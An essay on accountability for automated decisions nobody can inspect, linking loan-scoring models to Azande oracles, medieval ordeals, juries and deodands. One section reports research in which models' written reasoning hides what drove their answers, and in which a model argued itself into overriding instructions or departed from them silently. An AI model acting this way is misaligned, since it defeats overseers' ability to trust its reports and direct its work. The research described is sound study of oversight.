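# Accountability for decisions made by automated systems that humans cannot inspect

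## What it means to answer for a decision nobody can inspect

Software now makes or shapes decisions about loans, bail, welfare benefits and military targets, and much of it learned its rules from data rather than from a programmer. Accountability for these decisions concerns who must explain them and who bears the consequences when they are wrong. Parts of this problem are much older than computers, because people have often accepted verdicts from sources they could not question. Learning systems add a new difficulty, since even their builders may be unable to trace the reasons for a decision.

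An applicant asks a bank for a loan of 8,000 euros. The bank runs the application through a scoring model that a software firm built and trained on several hundred thousand past loans. The score falls below the bank's cut-off, and an employee phones the applicant with a refusal. When the applicant asks why, the employee doesn't know, and neither does the head of lending. The software firm can describe how it trained the model but not why this application scored so low. The one who should answer for the refusal could be the developer, meaning the firm that built the system, the deployer, meaning the bank that uses it to decide about others, or the employee who passed on the result. Some people would hold the machine itself responsible, and it may be that nobody answers for the decision.

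### Accountability and its neighbours

Writers on AI still use the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens developed for European government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. In the loan case, the actor is the bank and the forum might be a financial ombudsman. The bank gives its reasons for the refusal, and the ombudsman questions and judges them. The bank may then have to reconsider, pay, or face bad publicity.

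Scholars had disagreed about whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens kept it because the possibility of a penalty, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He used "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without the power to formally punish anyone. Publishing every number in the model on its website would make the bank transparent but not accountable, because no particular body would have to examine the numbers, question the bank or judge it.

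Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves praise or blame for what they did. Suppose an engineer at the software firm noticed during testing that the model marked down people with long hospital stays, kept quiet, and later left. The engineer is to blame even if no forum ever learns who it was. A head of lending who started last week may have to explain the same fault to a regulator, but deserves no blame for it.

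Answerability is narrower. To be answerable is to owe others one's reasons, whether or not one is at fault. If the employee who phoned could have sent the case for review, the applicant can fairly ask why that did not happen. The employee owes a reply, though "Bank policy rules it out for scores this low" may be a good one. Philosophers use these words in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, David Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's evaluative judgements in particular, while Angela Smith uses it for something closer to moral responsibility as a whole. Gary Watson uses "accountability" for the everyday practice of making moral demands on each other and reacting badly when others flout them, which needs no institution, whereas Bovens uses the word in an institutional sense.

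Liability, finally, is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. Where it is strict, the injured party does not have to prove fault, so the bank would owe the applicant money for a wrongful refusal even if it had tested the model very carefully and was blameless. The silent engineer might be blameworthy but owe nobody money. A bank that settles the claim on condition that it does not have to explain the refusal has met a liability without giving any account.

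### What blame requires

Traditionally, a person is to blame for an action only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing and seems to have an excuse. The excuse is weaker if he had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it, because then his ignorance is his own fault.

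The bank controlled a good deal: which model to buy, where to set the cut-off, whether a person reviews refusals. Knowledge is harder. Nobody there could have foreseen that this applicant would fail on these grounds. Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some hold that a person must have believed that an event of just this kind could follow; others settle for a more general belief, for instance that somebody would get hurt. On the strict reading the bank has an excuse for this refusal. On the looser one it is enough that the bank knew a model of this sort would wrongly turn down some people. The unread booklet has a counterpart too, since buying a system whose reasons nobody can trace looks a lot like arranging one's own ignorance. (Some philosophers would push the question back a step and ask whether the bank realised, when it signed the contract, that it was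 doing anything wrong. If it did not, they would excuse the purchase as well.)

Computers make both conditions harder to meet, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Users see only a small part of what the machine computes, and many people each contribute a little to the outcome. For the loan model, they included a data supplier, a design team, a sales department that described its accuracy and a risk committee that approved it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a further problem, a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

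### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

People may be unable to inspect an automated decision because someone keeps the system secret, because they lack the training to understand it, or because it is too complex for anyone to understand, including its builders. People call all of these systems "black boxes", although the remedies have little in common. A court can order the owner to disclose a secret system, and an expert witness can explain a technical one, but neither helps much when the system is too complex even for experts.

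Suppose a lender scores applicants with a ten-line points table. Two years with the same employer adds 30 points, an income above 30,000 euros adds 25, owning a home adds 20, and a missed payment in the past year subtracts 40. Six other lines work the same way. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 50. An applicant with a steady job, a good income, a rented flat and one missed payment, to whom no other line applies, scores 15. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 55. Anyone who has the table can work out what decided the case. If the lender keeps the table secret, the applicant can see no more of the reasoning than if a neural network had made the decision, but disclosing the table would be enough to reveal it.

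A large neural network instead turns the application into numbers and passes them through many layers, multiplying them by weights that training has repeatedly adjusted to reduce errors on past examples. No weight stands for a missed payment, and the effect of any one weight depends on the others and on the rest of the application. Nobody chose the weights' values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of such networks, says that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Anyone can download all of the roughly 27 billion weights in Google's open model Gemma-3-27B and still not know why it gave a particular answer. A loan model can be far smaller, which improves the chances of tracing its decisions.

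In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), Sarid and Ben-Zvi, two legal scholars writing about government agencies, call an algorithm inscrutable if people cannot independently verify its prediction when they receive it. People can verify a face recognition match by comparing the two photographs, even when the system's workings are opaque. They have nothing to check against when a system predicts that a borrower will not repay or that a defendant will reoffend on bail. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also do not count a system as inscrutable if it can show which data and calculations led to a prediction, or if people can explain its design.

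This test for accountability is useful because an official who has checked an output can answer for it without understanding the machine, but it is also demanding. A bank can learn over some years whether its model predicts well across ten thousand loans. But an applicant is asking about one loan, and an applicant who is refused never gets the chance to prove the score wrong by repaying. Sarid and Ben-Zvi count the missing reasons as a real drawback, but they do not conclude that agencies must give such systems up, because greater accuracy may sometimes outweigh it.

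### How far inspection reaches in late 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to make complex networks easier to inspect by working out what computations go on inside them. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the original network's internal activity as a list of features, many of which people can name. They also look for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a recognisable step. According to Barez and colleagues, the field has extracted such features from very large models, found circuits for particular tasks and used both to alter behaviour in targeted ways.

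According to the same survey, many behaviours still have no full explanation. Building one type of interpretable stand-in for a model of 9 billion weights can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and the survey describes doing the same for frontier models as intractable. Published explanations can also prove incomplete, even for small, closely studied networks. For toy networks trained on a piece of abstract algebra, one team published an account of the learned method in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore want analysts to report how much of a model they examined and, if they find no deceptive mechanism, to claim only that they found none in that part.

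According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successes in mechanistic interpretability come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. This is mildly encouraging for loan decisions, where the form hardly changes between applicants. It is less encouraging for AI agents that take long chains of actions, where a failure can build up over many steps.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement so far in *Would this change your answer?*, a project from the fellows programme of the AI company Anthropic. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and ran experiments to find the causes. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigators renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers,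 which indicated that the original names had caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues used 1,294 tested claims of this kind to check whether interpretability tools help predict such results. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change Gemma's behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three tools that read Gemma's internal activity. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of them. The team examined one tool closely and found that its output contained an explicit statement that the edited factor caused the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 claims where it did.

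Such tools had done well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk. A planted quirk tends to show up inside the network as out-of-place content, which natural behaviour does not produce. The result is limited because the team barred tools that intervene in the network, since those come close to running the experiment itself, and because a better reading tool may yet find what these missed. Still, it makes it seem less likely that people can find the cause of a disputed decision by examining the inside of the model afterwards.

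The experiments worked, though, and cost a dollar or two per investigation. A bank can similarly rerun a refused application without the missed payment, or with a different postcode, and see whether the score changes. This shows which change would have altered the result, but not how the model reached it. That might often be enough for an ombudsman, though whether the applicant has a legal right to it is a separate question. The test requires access to the model, and someone has to think of the right thing to change.

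A simpler approach is to ask the model for its reasons. Many current systems write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in plain language, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts such text as an explanation only if the steps matter causally and the conclusion depends on them. If replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that statement does not explain the answer.

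A model's written reasoning often leaves out what led to its answer. Researchers commonly test this by slipping a hint about the answer into the question and checking whether a model that relied on the hint mentions it. Reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites, adding that reasoning models are still more faithful than other kinds. Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes keep "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer, but that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. A model can probably decide a routine loan application without writing anything down, so any reasoning it did write would be less reliable.

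A model's reasoning can look responsible even when it leads the model to disobey its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of three models, some of them now fairly old, that had been told to stay faithful to a contrary source document. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued for overriding the source, typically on the grounds that it was misinformation, and then departed from it. A reader who hadn't seen the original instruction would see only careful thinking. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of cases. Reassuringly, models that explicitly reasoned towards following the source almost always did so.

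Asking a model to explain its decision afterwards is no safer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, then trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the team found no sign that a model has special knowledge of what causes its own behaviour. Earlier findings on this were mixed. Training models to explain themselves in free text had mixed success. Some explanations included confident, specific predictions that were often wrong, and they misled the stronger models that relied on them.

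*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that being unable to inspect a system matters less than it seems. On Bovens's model, a forum, the body to which an actor answers, judges the explanation the actor offers, and forums have never seen inside human heads either. A model's stated rationale can therefore serve as an account even if the model produced it after the fact, because it shows which priorities the system expresses and lets auditors trace them back to the training data. The paper's experiments support part of this argument. Three models trained on norm-breaking examples began to justify their choices by self-interest, where they had previously appealed to safety.

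The comparison with people leaves out the last part of Bovens's definition, that the actor may face consequences. An employee who gives the ombudsman a false reason can lose their job, but a model faces no such penalty. Nguyen and colleagues treat the system as a "proxy actor" only for an audit and deny that it is a moral agent. They also found that the actions their models chose differed systematically from the rationales the models gave. To use the loan model's stated reason, an auditor would have to change the application so that the reason no longer applied, run it again and see whether the model still refused the loan.

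## Before 1215: decisions credited to nature and to God

People were running cases twice to check the first answer long before software existed. The Azande, who live around the watershed of the Nile and the Uele in central Africa, gave poison to a chicken to decide a case, then repeated the test on another chicken. Medieval European courts made people carry hot iron and left the verdict to God. In both places, people seem to have made more of the decision themselves than they acknowledged.

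### The Azande poison oracle

When someone died in an Azande family, the relatives assumed that a witch was responsible and wanted only to learn the witch's name. In *Witchcraft*, the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard (1935) drew on twenty months of fieldwork to show that Azande believed this while also understanding physical causes. If termites ate through the posts of a granary and it fell on a man, Azande knew about the termites. They used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell just when that man was resting under it. Witchcraft was also the only cause anyone could act on, because it came from a person.

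To find the person, the Azande consulted *benge*, a poison similar to strychnine that they made from the root of a creeper. Photographs in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* show operators, one of them a boy, giving it to fowls. The questioner sat nearby and addressed the poison: if this man is making my brother ill, kill the fowl, and if he is not, spare it. According to the museum, the Azande did this away from the homesteads, partly for secrecy and partly to guard against witchcraft.

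Evans-Pritchard's 1937 book, *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande*, describes a second test that used another fowl and reversed the question. When the first bird had died, the questioner told the poison to spare the second if the verdict was true. A guilty verdict therefore required the first bird to die and the second to live, and an innocent verdict required the reverse. If both birds died or both lived, the verdict did not count.

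The second test could expose a bad dose, because poison so strong that it killed every fowl, or so weak that it killed none, could never produce a valid verdict. It could not show whether the deaths had anything to do with witches. If each bird had an even chance of dying, half of all double tests would still give a valid verdict, and half of those would find the person guilty.

When two tests disagreed, or when events proved a verdict wrong, Azande looked for a fault in that particular test, such as the wrong poison, a taboo the operator had broken, or witchcraft that had spoiled the batch. Evans-Pritchard found that they did not ask whether oracles worked at all.

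People blamed the original misfortune on the neighbour whom the verdict named. For an illness, the neighbour had only to say he was sorry and had known nothing about it, and blow some water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill. A death had more serious consequences. In earlier times the witch usually paid compensation, and execution was rare; under British rule the relatives made vengeance magic instead. Evans-Pritchard does not describe anyone calling the questioner to account, although the questioner chose which names to put to the poison, and people put forward only the names of those they were on bad terms with. Nobles were immune from accusation, and rich commoners mostly were too.

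A dissatisfied party could appeal to a higher oracle and finally to the king's, which used the same poison in the same way. *Spiders In and Out of Court*, Zeitlyn's study of divination in Cameroon, uses Evans-Pritchard's material to show that the king's authority behind the oracle's verdicts discouraged challenges. Only kings and princes could see the verdicts contradict each other. One family might be told that a witch had killed its relative, while another was told that its own vengeance magic had caused the same death. The rulers did not discuss these contradictions and had little reason to, since their power rested largely on controlling the oracles.

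Other peoples did hold someone accountable for a divination. Zeitlyn cites an old law of the Bamoun kingdom in Cameroon about asking a diviner whether an important man would survive an illness. If the diviner said the man would live and he died, the authorities killed the client who had asked. Among the Mambila, diviners read verdicts from the way a spider or land crab disturbs a set of leaf cards. Even if people believe the verdict comes from the animal, the diviners who "caught" the witch have to appear as prosecution witnesses when a witchcraft case goes on to the national courts. Several people from one village spent more than a year in custody before being acquitted.

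*Benge* has disappeared. According to Markó's *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic*, Azande turned to a neighbouring people's oracle, in which the operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the verdict from where it dies and how its body lies. This seems to leave the operator more room for interpretation than *benge* did, where the bird either lived or died.

### Hot iron and cold water

Medieval courts used ordeals mainly when they lacked other proof, for instance when a charge rested on neighbours' suspicion and no witness would swear to it. Contemporaries called the result *judicium Dei*, the judgement of God.

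Trial by hot iron took about a week. Under the laws of Athelstan, a tenth-century English king, the accused came to the priest three days before the test, lived on bread, water, salt and herbs, and attended mass each day. He swore that he was innocent before the test began. In the liturgy in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Ordeal Formuals*, the priest picked up the iron from before the altar with tongs and sang as he carried it to the fire. He blessed the place and sprinkled the iron with holy water. While it heated, he said mass and gave the accused communion. He then asked God's blessing on the iron "for the discerning of the right judgment of God", and the accused picked it up and carried it nine feet. The court kept the hand covered and sealed for three days. If there was festering blood along the track of the iron, the accused was judged guilty.

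In the ordeal of cold water, the priest commanded the water not to receive the man if he was guilty by deed, consent or knowledge. The officials then lowered him in. If he floated, he counted as guilty, because the water that had received him in baptism had rejected him. If he sank, he counted as innocent, and they had to pull him out quickly.

Neither result was as clear as whether a chicken had died. *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* (2003) quotes the historian D. W. Rollason, who points out that, without modern hygiene, any burn must have festered somewhat after three days. Somebody had to decide whether it had festered enough. Somebody also had to apply the conventions about how long to heat the iron. Oddly, the surviving records show little sign of courts disagreeing about what they saw.

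Most people seem to have passed the ordeal. Larson's *Playing with Fire* reports figures by the historian Robert Bartlett showing that just under two thirds passed in England, where more than four in five ordeals were by water. Larson also retells a sermon story by Caesarius of Heisterbach about a fisherman who, as the whole town knew, was sleeping with a woman he had not married. He confessed to a priest, carried the hot iron unharmed, and was acquitted. Later, out on the river, he thought of going back to her, and the water burned his hand like hot iron. Like the Azande explanation of the spoiled batch, the story defends the method despite an obviously wrong result, in this case by supposing that God had judged the state of the man's soul rather than the facts of the charge.

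### Whitman's moral comfort thesis

James Whitman, a legal historian at Yale, argued in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008) that ordeals were used mainly because it was hard to find anyone willing to pass sentence. In his view the community usually already knew, or strongly suspected, who was guilty. Gallanis's review of the book, *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial*, describes the dangers to judges and witnesses. The defendant's kin might take revenge on them, and their souls were also at risk, since a Christian who helped to put someone to death might be committing murder. In the fourth century Basil the Great had wanted even soldiers who killed lawfully to stay away from communion for three years.

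Whitman calls the procedures that eased this fear "moral comfort" procedures and distinguishes two kinds. One is responsibility-shifting, which makes another agent carry all or part of the burden of judgement. The ordeal left the verdict to God, so the judge did not have to decide and witnesses did not have to swear a perilous oath. A more recent example is the firing squad in which one member, nobody knows which, has a blank cartridge, so each can hope that someone else fired the fatal shot.

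Agency denial does not require another agent. A judge can pass a death sentence and disclaim any real part in it by saying that the law decided. The classic statement is Augustine's, which the canon lawyer Gratian repeated in the twelfth century. Augustine told the judge of a criminal who deserved death that "it is the law that kills him, not you". Later canonists specified that the judge did not sin if the condemnation was just, which included following the correct procedure. In the loan example, an employee who says that bank policy rules out scores this low is denying agency in the same way.

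The ordeal offered comfort, but it also involved the priest in the bloodshed. Canon 18 of the Fourth Lateran Council, which Pope Innocent III convened in 1215, forbade clergy to bless or consecrate ordeals by water or hot iron. The rest of the canon fits Whitman's reading rather well, because it concerns the purity of the clergy and not the reliability of the test. In the translation *Fourth Council of Lateran*, it bars clerics from writing letters that order bloody punishments and from commanding mercenaries, and it bars those in the higher orders from surgery that involves burning or cutting.

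Doubts about the reliability and legitimacy of ordeals were much older than 1215. Baldwin (1961), in *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals*, traces papal condemnations back to the ninth century. Pope Nicholas I objected in 867 that judicial duels tempted God, and Stephen V called the iron and water trials superstitious inventions. Other popes and councils allowed exceptions, and Ivo, bishop of Chartres, attacked ordeals in five letters and permitted them in four. The canon of 1215 did not ban ordeals from secular courts; Honorius III made that ban explicit in 1222. But the tests lost much of their authority without a priest's blessing, and the effect was quick in England, Normandy and Denmark. English courts turned to juries. Witch trials still used the water test in the seventeenth century.

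Gallanis thinks Whitman was wrong to dismiss the older view that ordeals were meant to establish facts by asking God, the only witness certain to have seen everything. A court roll from Norfolk in 1198 records that a local jury accused a woman of a killing. She went to the ordeal and passed. The jury then reported a rumour that three men had done it; two died in prison, and the third went to the ordeal. The jurors can hardly have been sure of the woman's guilt, or the case would have stopped with her. Guilt must often have been even more doubtful in cases of theft, which was more common than homicide. Gallanis concludes that the ordeal provided both proof and comfort, and that we need not choose between them. He also raises questions about Whitman's larger argument, that jury instructions about reasonable doubt in the 1780s grew out of the same fears. He asks how those fears survived the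 Reformation, how English law was connected with Continental law, and why the instruction appeared only then.

*Convictions*, a more hostile review in The New Republic, asks why judges needed comforting if everyone already knew who was guilty. Judges may have feared sinning even through a just execution, since Basil's soldiers owed penance even for killings nobody thought wrongful. But Augustine's maxim covers only a man who is killed justly. A judge who relied on it still had to worry about condemning the wrong person, so his peace of mind depended on the facts. For the period when ordeals flourished, Gallanis's mixed view looks more plausible.

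### Leeson's model and the Várad register

The economist Leeson (2012) argued in *Ordeals* that the ordeal was an attempt at fact-finding and that it worked because people believed in it.

Suppose a hundred people are accused of theft and half of them are guilty. Each can settle for 10 shillings or carry the hot iron. Those who pass the ordeal pay nothing, and those who fail receive a punishment they would pay 100 shillings to avoid. If they are all certain that God will expose the guilty and protect the innocent, the guilty will settle because 10 shillings is less than 100, and the innocent will choose the iron because they expect to pay nothing. The fifty who choose the iron are then exactly the innocent ones, so the priest needs no other evidence and can let the iron cool or judge their wounds leniently.

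A guilty person does not have to be certain that he will fail the ordeal to avoid it. If he puts the chance of failing at *q*, he expects to lose 100*q* by undergoing it, so he would choose it only when *q* is below one in ten. More generally, the guilty stay away as long as they think the chance of failing is higher than the loss from settling divided by the loss from failing.

This arrangement works less well when some of the guilty are sceptics. If five of the fifty guilty people think that the priest fakes the result, they carry the iron along with the fifty innocent people, and the priest cannot tell which five are guilty. Condemning a few at random to keep the others afraid would mostly hurt the innocent, who make up ten in eleven of the group. The Big Questions' *Trial by Ordeal* (2010) uses the model to predict that most ordeals should end in acquittal and that courts should refuse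 the ordeal to unbelievers, and it says there is some historical evidence for both.

The most detailed record comes from Várad in medieval Hungary (now Oradea, Romania), where courts sent people from some 600 places to carry the hot iron. Its register runs from 1208 to 1235 but has entries for only fourteen of those years. *The Trial by Hot Iron Ceremony* (1999) counts 345 ordeals in the register. It also counts 61 cases in which the parties settled, 29 in which somebody failed to appear and 26 in which somebody confessed. If the 345 include these cases, about a third of the ordeals never took place, as one would expect if the prospect of carrying the iron frightened people with something to hide.

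Some individual entries fit Leeson's sorting mechanism less neatly. In a 1220 dispute over an ox, a man called Saden was ready to carry the iron, but his opponent, Zauida, gave up the case and said he had taken the ox by mistake. Zauida may have acted out of fear, but he was not the one who had to touch the iron. In another case that year, one party brought a man to carry the iron for him. The mechanism can perhaps be extended to cover a substitute, but the simple version assumes that the person who decides whether to undergo the ordeal is the one who risks being burned.

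People also had more ordinary reasons to settle. A great many medieval disputes ended in settlement whatever the method of proof, and an innocent person might well pay a mark of silver to avoid a burned hand. Stephen White, a historian cited in *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof*, studied western French lawsuits in which people proposed ordeals as a bargaining move. He suspected that the prospect of an ordeal often made the outcome less certain for both sides.

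Frequent acquittals also fit explanations other than Leeson's. Margaret Kerr and two colleagues, whose study Gallanis cites, suggested that English ordeals were a means of mercy, letting people who were probably guilty escape death or mutilation. Larson adds their physical explanation of the water test, that passing depended mostly on buoyancy. On either account, most people pass, including the guilty.

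The model also requires the penalty for confessing to be much lighter than the penalty for failing the ordeal. At Várad a settlement could cost a few marks. Where the two penalties for a serious crime were much the same, a guilty believer had little to lose by trying the iron, so willingness to undergo the ordeal would no longer distinguish the guilty from the innocent. The mechanism may have worked in some places, but the evidence for it as a general account of ordeals fits other explanations about as well.

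### Human discretion and the comparison with machines

Even on the most charitable reading, people made many of the decisions. Neighbours decided whom to accuse, courts decided whether the evidence was weak enough to call for an ordeal, and others heated the iron and judged the burn. Ian Pilarczyk's *Between a Rock and a Hot Place* (1996) finds enough tampering and enough highly improbable verdicts to conclude that a community could get the result it wanted, but still considers the ordeal largely rational for its time.

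That result was not always merciful. The chronicler Ephraim ben Jacob describes an ordeal in 1171 that tested a witness's accusation against an innocent Jew. The Christians in charge arranged for the witness to float and declared that he had told the truth, although under the usual rule floating would have counted against him.

People could also set God's verdict aside. Henry II of England evidently trusted neighbours' suspicion more than the water ordeal. In 1176 he ordered that people who passed it must still leave the kingdom if the community and the local knights had accused them of murder or another serious felony.

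Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum that can judge it. The ordeal involved many actors, but they gave hardly any account of their conduct. A condemned man could in principle complain that the priest had overheated the iron. If he accepted that God had decided the verdict, however, the priest had nothing to explain, and no forum could question God. The Azande king was a forum of sorts, but he decided appeals by repeating the poison test on another chicken. Ascribing the verdict to a higher power kept people from having to explain any discretion they had used in reaching it, whether or not they had used it honestly.

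The ordeal is less like an automated decision than it first appears. If Leeson is right, it was secret but not inscrutable. The priest knew why the hand had healed and could have explained it, but doing so would have destroyed the belief on which the method depended. A lender that hides a simple points table could also explain its decisions, but the staff of a bank that uses a neural network may not know the reasons themselves.

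Automated systems also differ from ordeals in that people build them and can change them. A loan model has a developer who chose its training data and can retrain it. The bank can stop using the model, and investigators can rerun a case with one detail altered. Nobody designed the river used in a trial by water, and a court that burned a man's hand could not test the same charge again with one fact changed. The Azande could repeat their test on another chicken, but they had no independent way of finding out who the witches were.

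Finally, believers had reason to submit to the ordeal because they thought that God, as judge, knew everything and was just. A lender can claim at most that its model is right more often than the alternatives, though people can check that claim in a way they could not check God's judgement.

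## From 1215 to the modern state: human judgment and the duty to give reasons

Once priests stopped blessing the iron and water used in trials by ordeal, courts needed people to decide guilt. On the Continent this was mostly done by judges, and in England by groups of local men. Judges and officials later had to explain their decisions, but English jurors have never had to.

### Judges and jurors

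The Fourth Lateran Council ended the clergy's part in ordeals and approved a procedure that Pope Innocent III had devised for clerics suspected of breaking church law. A judge could open a case, gather the facts and decide guilt without an accuser. Gallanis explains that accusers were scarce because anyone who failed to prove a charge could be punished himself. Secular courts adopted this inquisitorial procedure during the thirteenth century, and in some circumstances they tortured defendants to get a confession.

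One person now controlled a case from its opening to the verdict, so canon lawyers restricted how he could decide it. He had to judge by the evidence presented and not by his "conscience", a word that covered both his moral convictions and anything he knew about the facts himself. A judge who had seen the defendant in another town on the day of the killing could not add that to the record. The historian Whitman thinks the rule kept judges at a safe moral distance from the bloodshed. A rule like this also helps anyone who reviews the case, since the grounds for the verdict should all be in the record. Judges still had some discretion, because they were supposed to look for proofs that allowed no doubt and had to decide for themselves when they had found them.

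England had no replacement ready. In 1219 the council of the young Henry III suggested keeping some people accused of serious crimes in prison and letting others leave the country. After some experimenting, the king's judges settled on having local men swear an oath and say whether the accused was guilty. Neighbours had long reported their suspicions, but the courts had left the verdict to God. The legal historian S. F. C. Milsom, whom Gallanis quotes, called the change "an upset beyond modern imagination".

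Early jurors were partly witnesses. Courts chose them from the area so that they would know what had happened or could find out, and nobody could examine what they had learned outside court. By the end of the seventeenth century, and probably earlier, jurors were deciding on evidence they heard in court. In 1726 a chief justice held that a juror with private knowledge must testify to it openly rather than share it quietly with the other jurors. By then the public could hear nearly all the evidence jurors were supposed to rely on, but not how they reasoned from it.

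Judges had their own reasons to like juries. Even in civil cases, medieval English judges tried to leave questions of both law and fact to the jury. James Fitzjames Stephen wrote in the nineteenth century that the jury "saves judges from the responsibility" of deciding guilt on their opinion alone. Whitman calls this responsibility-shifting, though the responsibility now fell on jurors, who could feel its burden.

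For a time the authorities also punished jurors for their verdicts. In 1670 a London jury acquitted William Penn and William Mead of unlawful and tumultuous assembly. The court fined the jurors for ignoring "full and manifest" evidence. One of them, Edward Bushel, challenged his imprisonment through habeas corpus, a writ that requires a jailer to state why he is holding someone.

In his opinion in *Records of Judicial Cases (1670-88)*, Chief Justice Vaughan found the stated cause insufficient. He wrote that a judge and a jury may draw different conclusions from the same testimony, just as two lawyers often reach opposite conclusions from the same case. If a judge could settle the facts and then punish jurors who disagreed, the jury would be "but a troublesome delay". Jurors might deserve punishment for corruptly acquitting against evidence they themselves found plain, but nobody had alleged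 that. According to the barristers' chambers 6KBW, people at the time suggested that Vaughan acted partly out of political expediency.

Vaughan also objected that the jailer's statement did not describe the evidence, so the court could not judge its strength. The jailer therefore had to give reasons that a court could check, while the jurors did not have to give any. Vaughan did describe one limited kind of questioning. When a verdict surprised the judge, he would ask what the jury had found on a particular fact and explain its legal effect, and the jury would correct its verdict.

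By Bovens's definition, jurors after 1670 were hardly accountable, because they gave no explanation and faced no penalty for an honest verdict. But this protection served a good purpose, since a juror who risks prison for acquitting will probably convict when the judge wants a conviction. Exempting people from answering for their decisions can protect those decisions from powerful people, but it can also hide powerful people's influence on them.

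### The deodand

From at least the thirteenth century, an English inquest jury examining an unexpected death could name an animal or object as its cause. The animal or object then became a deodand, a gift to God, and its owner forfeited it or its value to the Crown, or to a local lord to whom the Crown had granted the right. The owner did not have to be at fault. Someone who lent a sword, for example, lost it if the borrower killed a person with it.

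Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes the death of William le Cupere in August 1272. He had climbed Cauldwell church to work when he saw two pigeons in the belfry, went in after them and fell through an opening. The jury named the ladder he had used, worth sixpence, as the deodand, although he was no longer on it when he fell. The prior of Cauldwell also had to pay a fine for taking the ladder away without permission. Kirton-Darling suspects that the jury somehow connected the prior with the death and meant the deodand as an informal safety penalty.

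In another case a drunken seaman fell from a mast. The jury blamed his drunkenness and a rope worth ten shillings, and found that nothing else on the ship had been moving. Movement was one of the usual tests for a deodand, so the finding spared the owner the loss of the ship. Choices like these make it doubtful that juries thought the objects were wicked. Some Continental courts put animals on trial, but an English inquest jury first established how someone had died and then decided which object to name and what it was worth.

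Juries used this freedom against the railways. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train hit a landslide at Sonning. The company had put its third-class coaches close to the engine, and the heavy goods behind crushed them. Nine people died. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and set a deodand of £1,000. *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would get £100 each, but the company's accounts apparently show no payment to the local lord who might have passed the money on. Other juries set deodands as high as £2,000. Companies sent lawyers and directors to the inquests, and the Queen's Bench, a higher court, struck down many of the awards on technical grounds.

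In 1846 Parliament considered two bills together, one to abolish deodands and one to let families claim compensation. According to Hansard, the Attorney General complained that the payment for a deodand depended on the value of the object and not on the harm. A death caused by a cheap cart could therefore lead to a smaller payment than one caused by a locomotive. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, objected that a stable keeper who lent an unmanageable horse to a drunken apprentice could escape all consequences if it killed somebody, while a railway company might have to pay after a wheel came off even if it had inspected the wheels before departure.

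Lord Campbell, who introduced both bills, pointed out that a passenger with a broken leg could sue a negligent company but the family of a dead passenger could not. He expected the railways to resist the compensation bill, and Hansard records him telling the Lords that one company alone could muster eighty votes in the Commons. The Commons voted 51 to 6 against sending the question of deodands to a committee and passed the abolition. According to Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition*, coroners' juries could not order such forfeitures from 1 September 1846 onward.

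The new right helped the families less than it appeared to. They had to prove negligence and financial loss in a formal court, which many could not afford. Judges held that workers had accepted the dangers of a job by signing the contract. Stuart Wortley, another member of Parliament, had warned of something like this. He called deodands a "cheap and ready compensation" for the poor, and said a claim against the railway servant at fault was useless because he was usually "a man of straw". Lord Campbell had told the Lords that relatives got nothing under the old law, but Kirton-Darling found cases in which they received something. After the stuntman Robert Cocking died in 1837 because his parachute failed to open, the Treasury gave the forfeited parachute to a fund for his widow.

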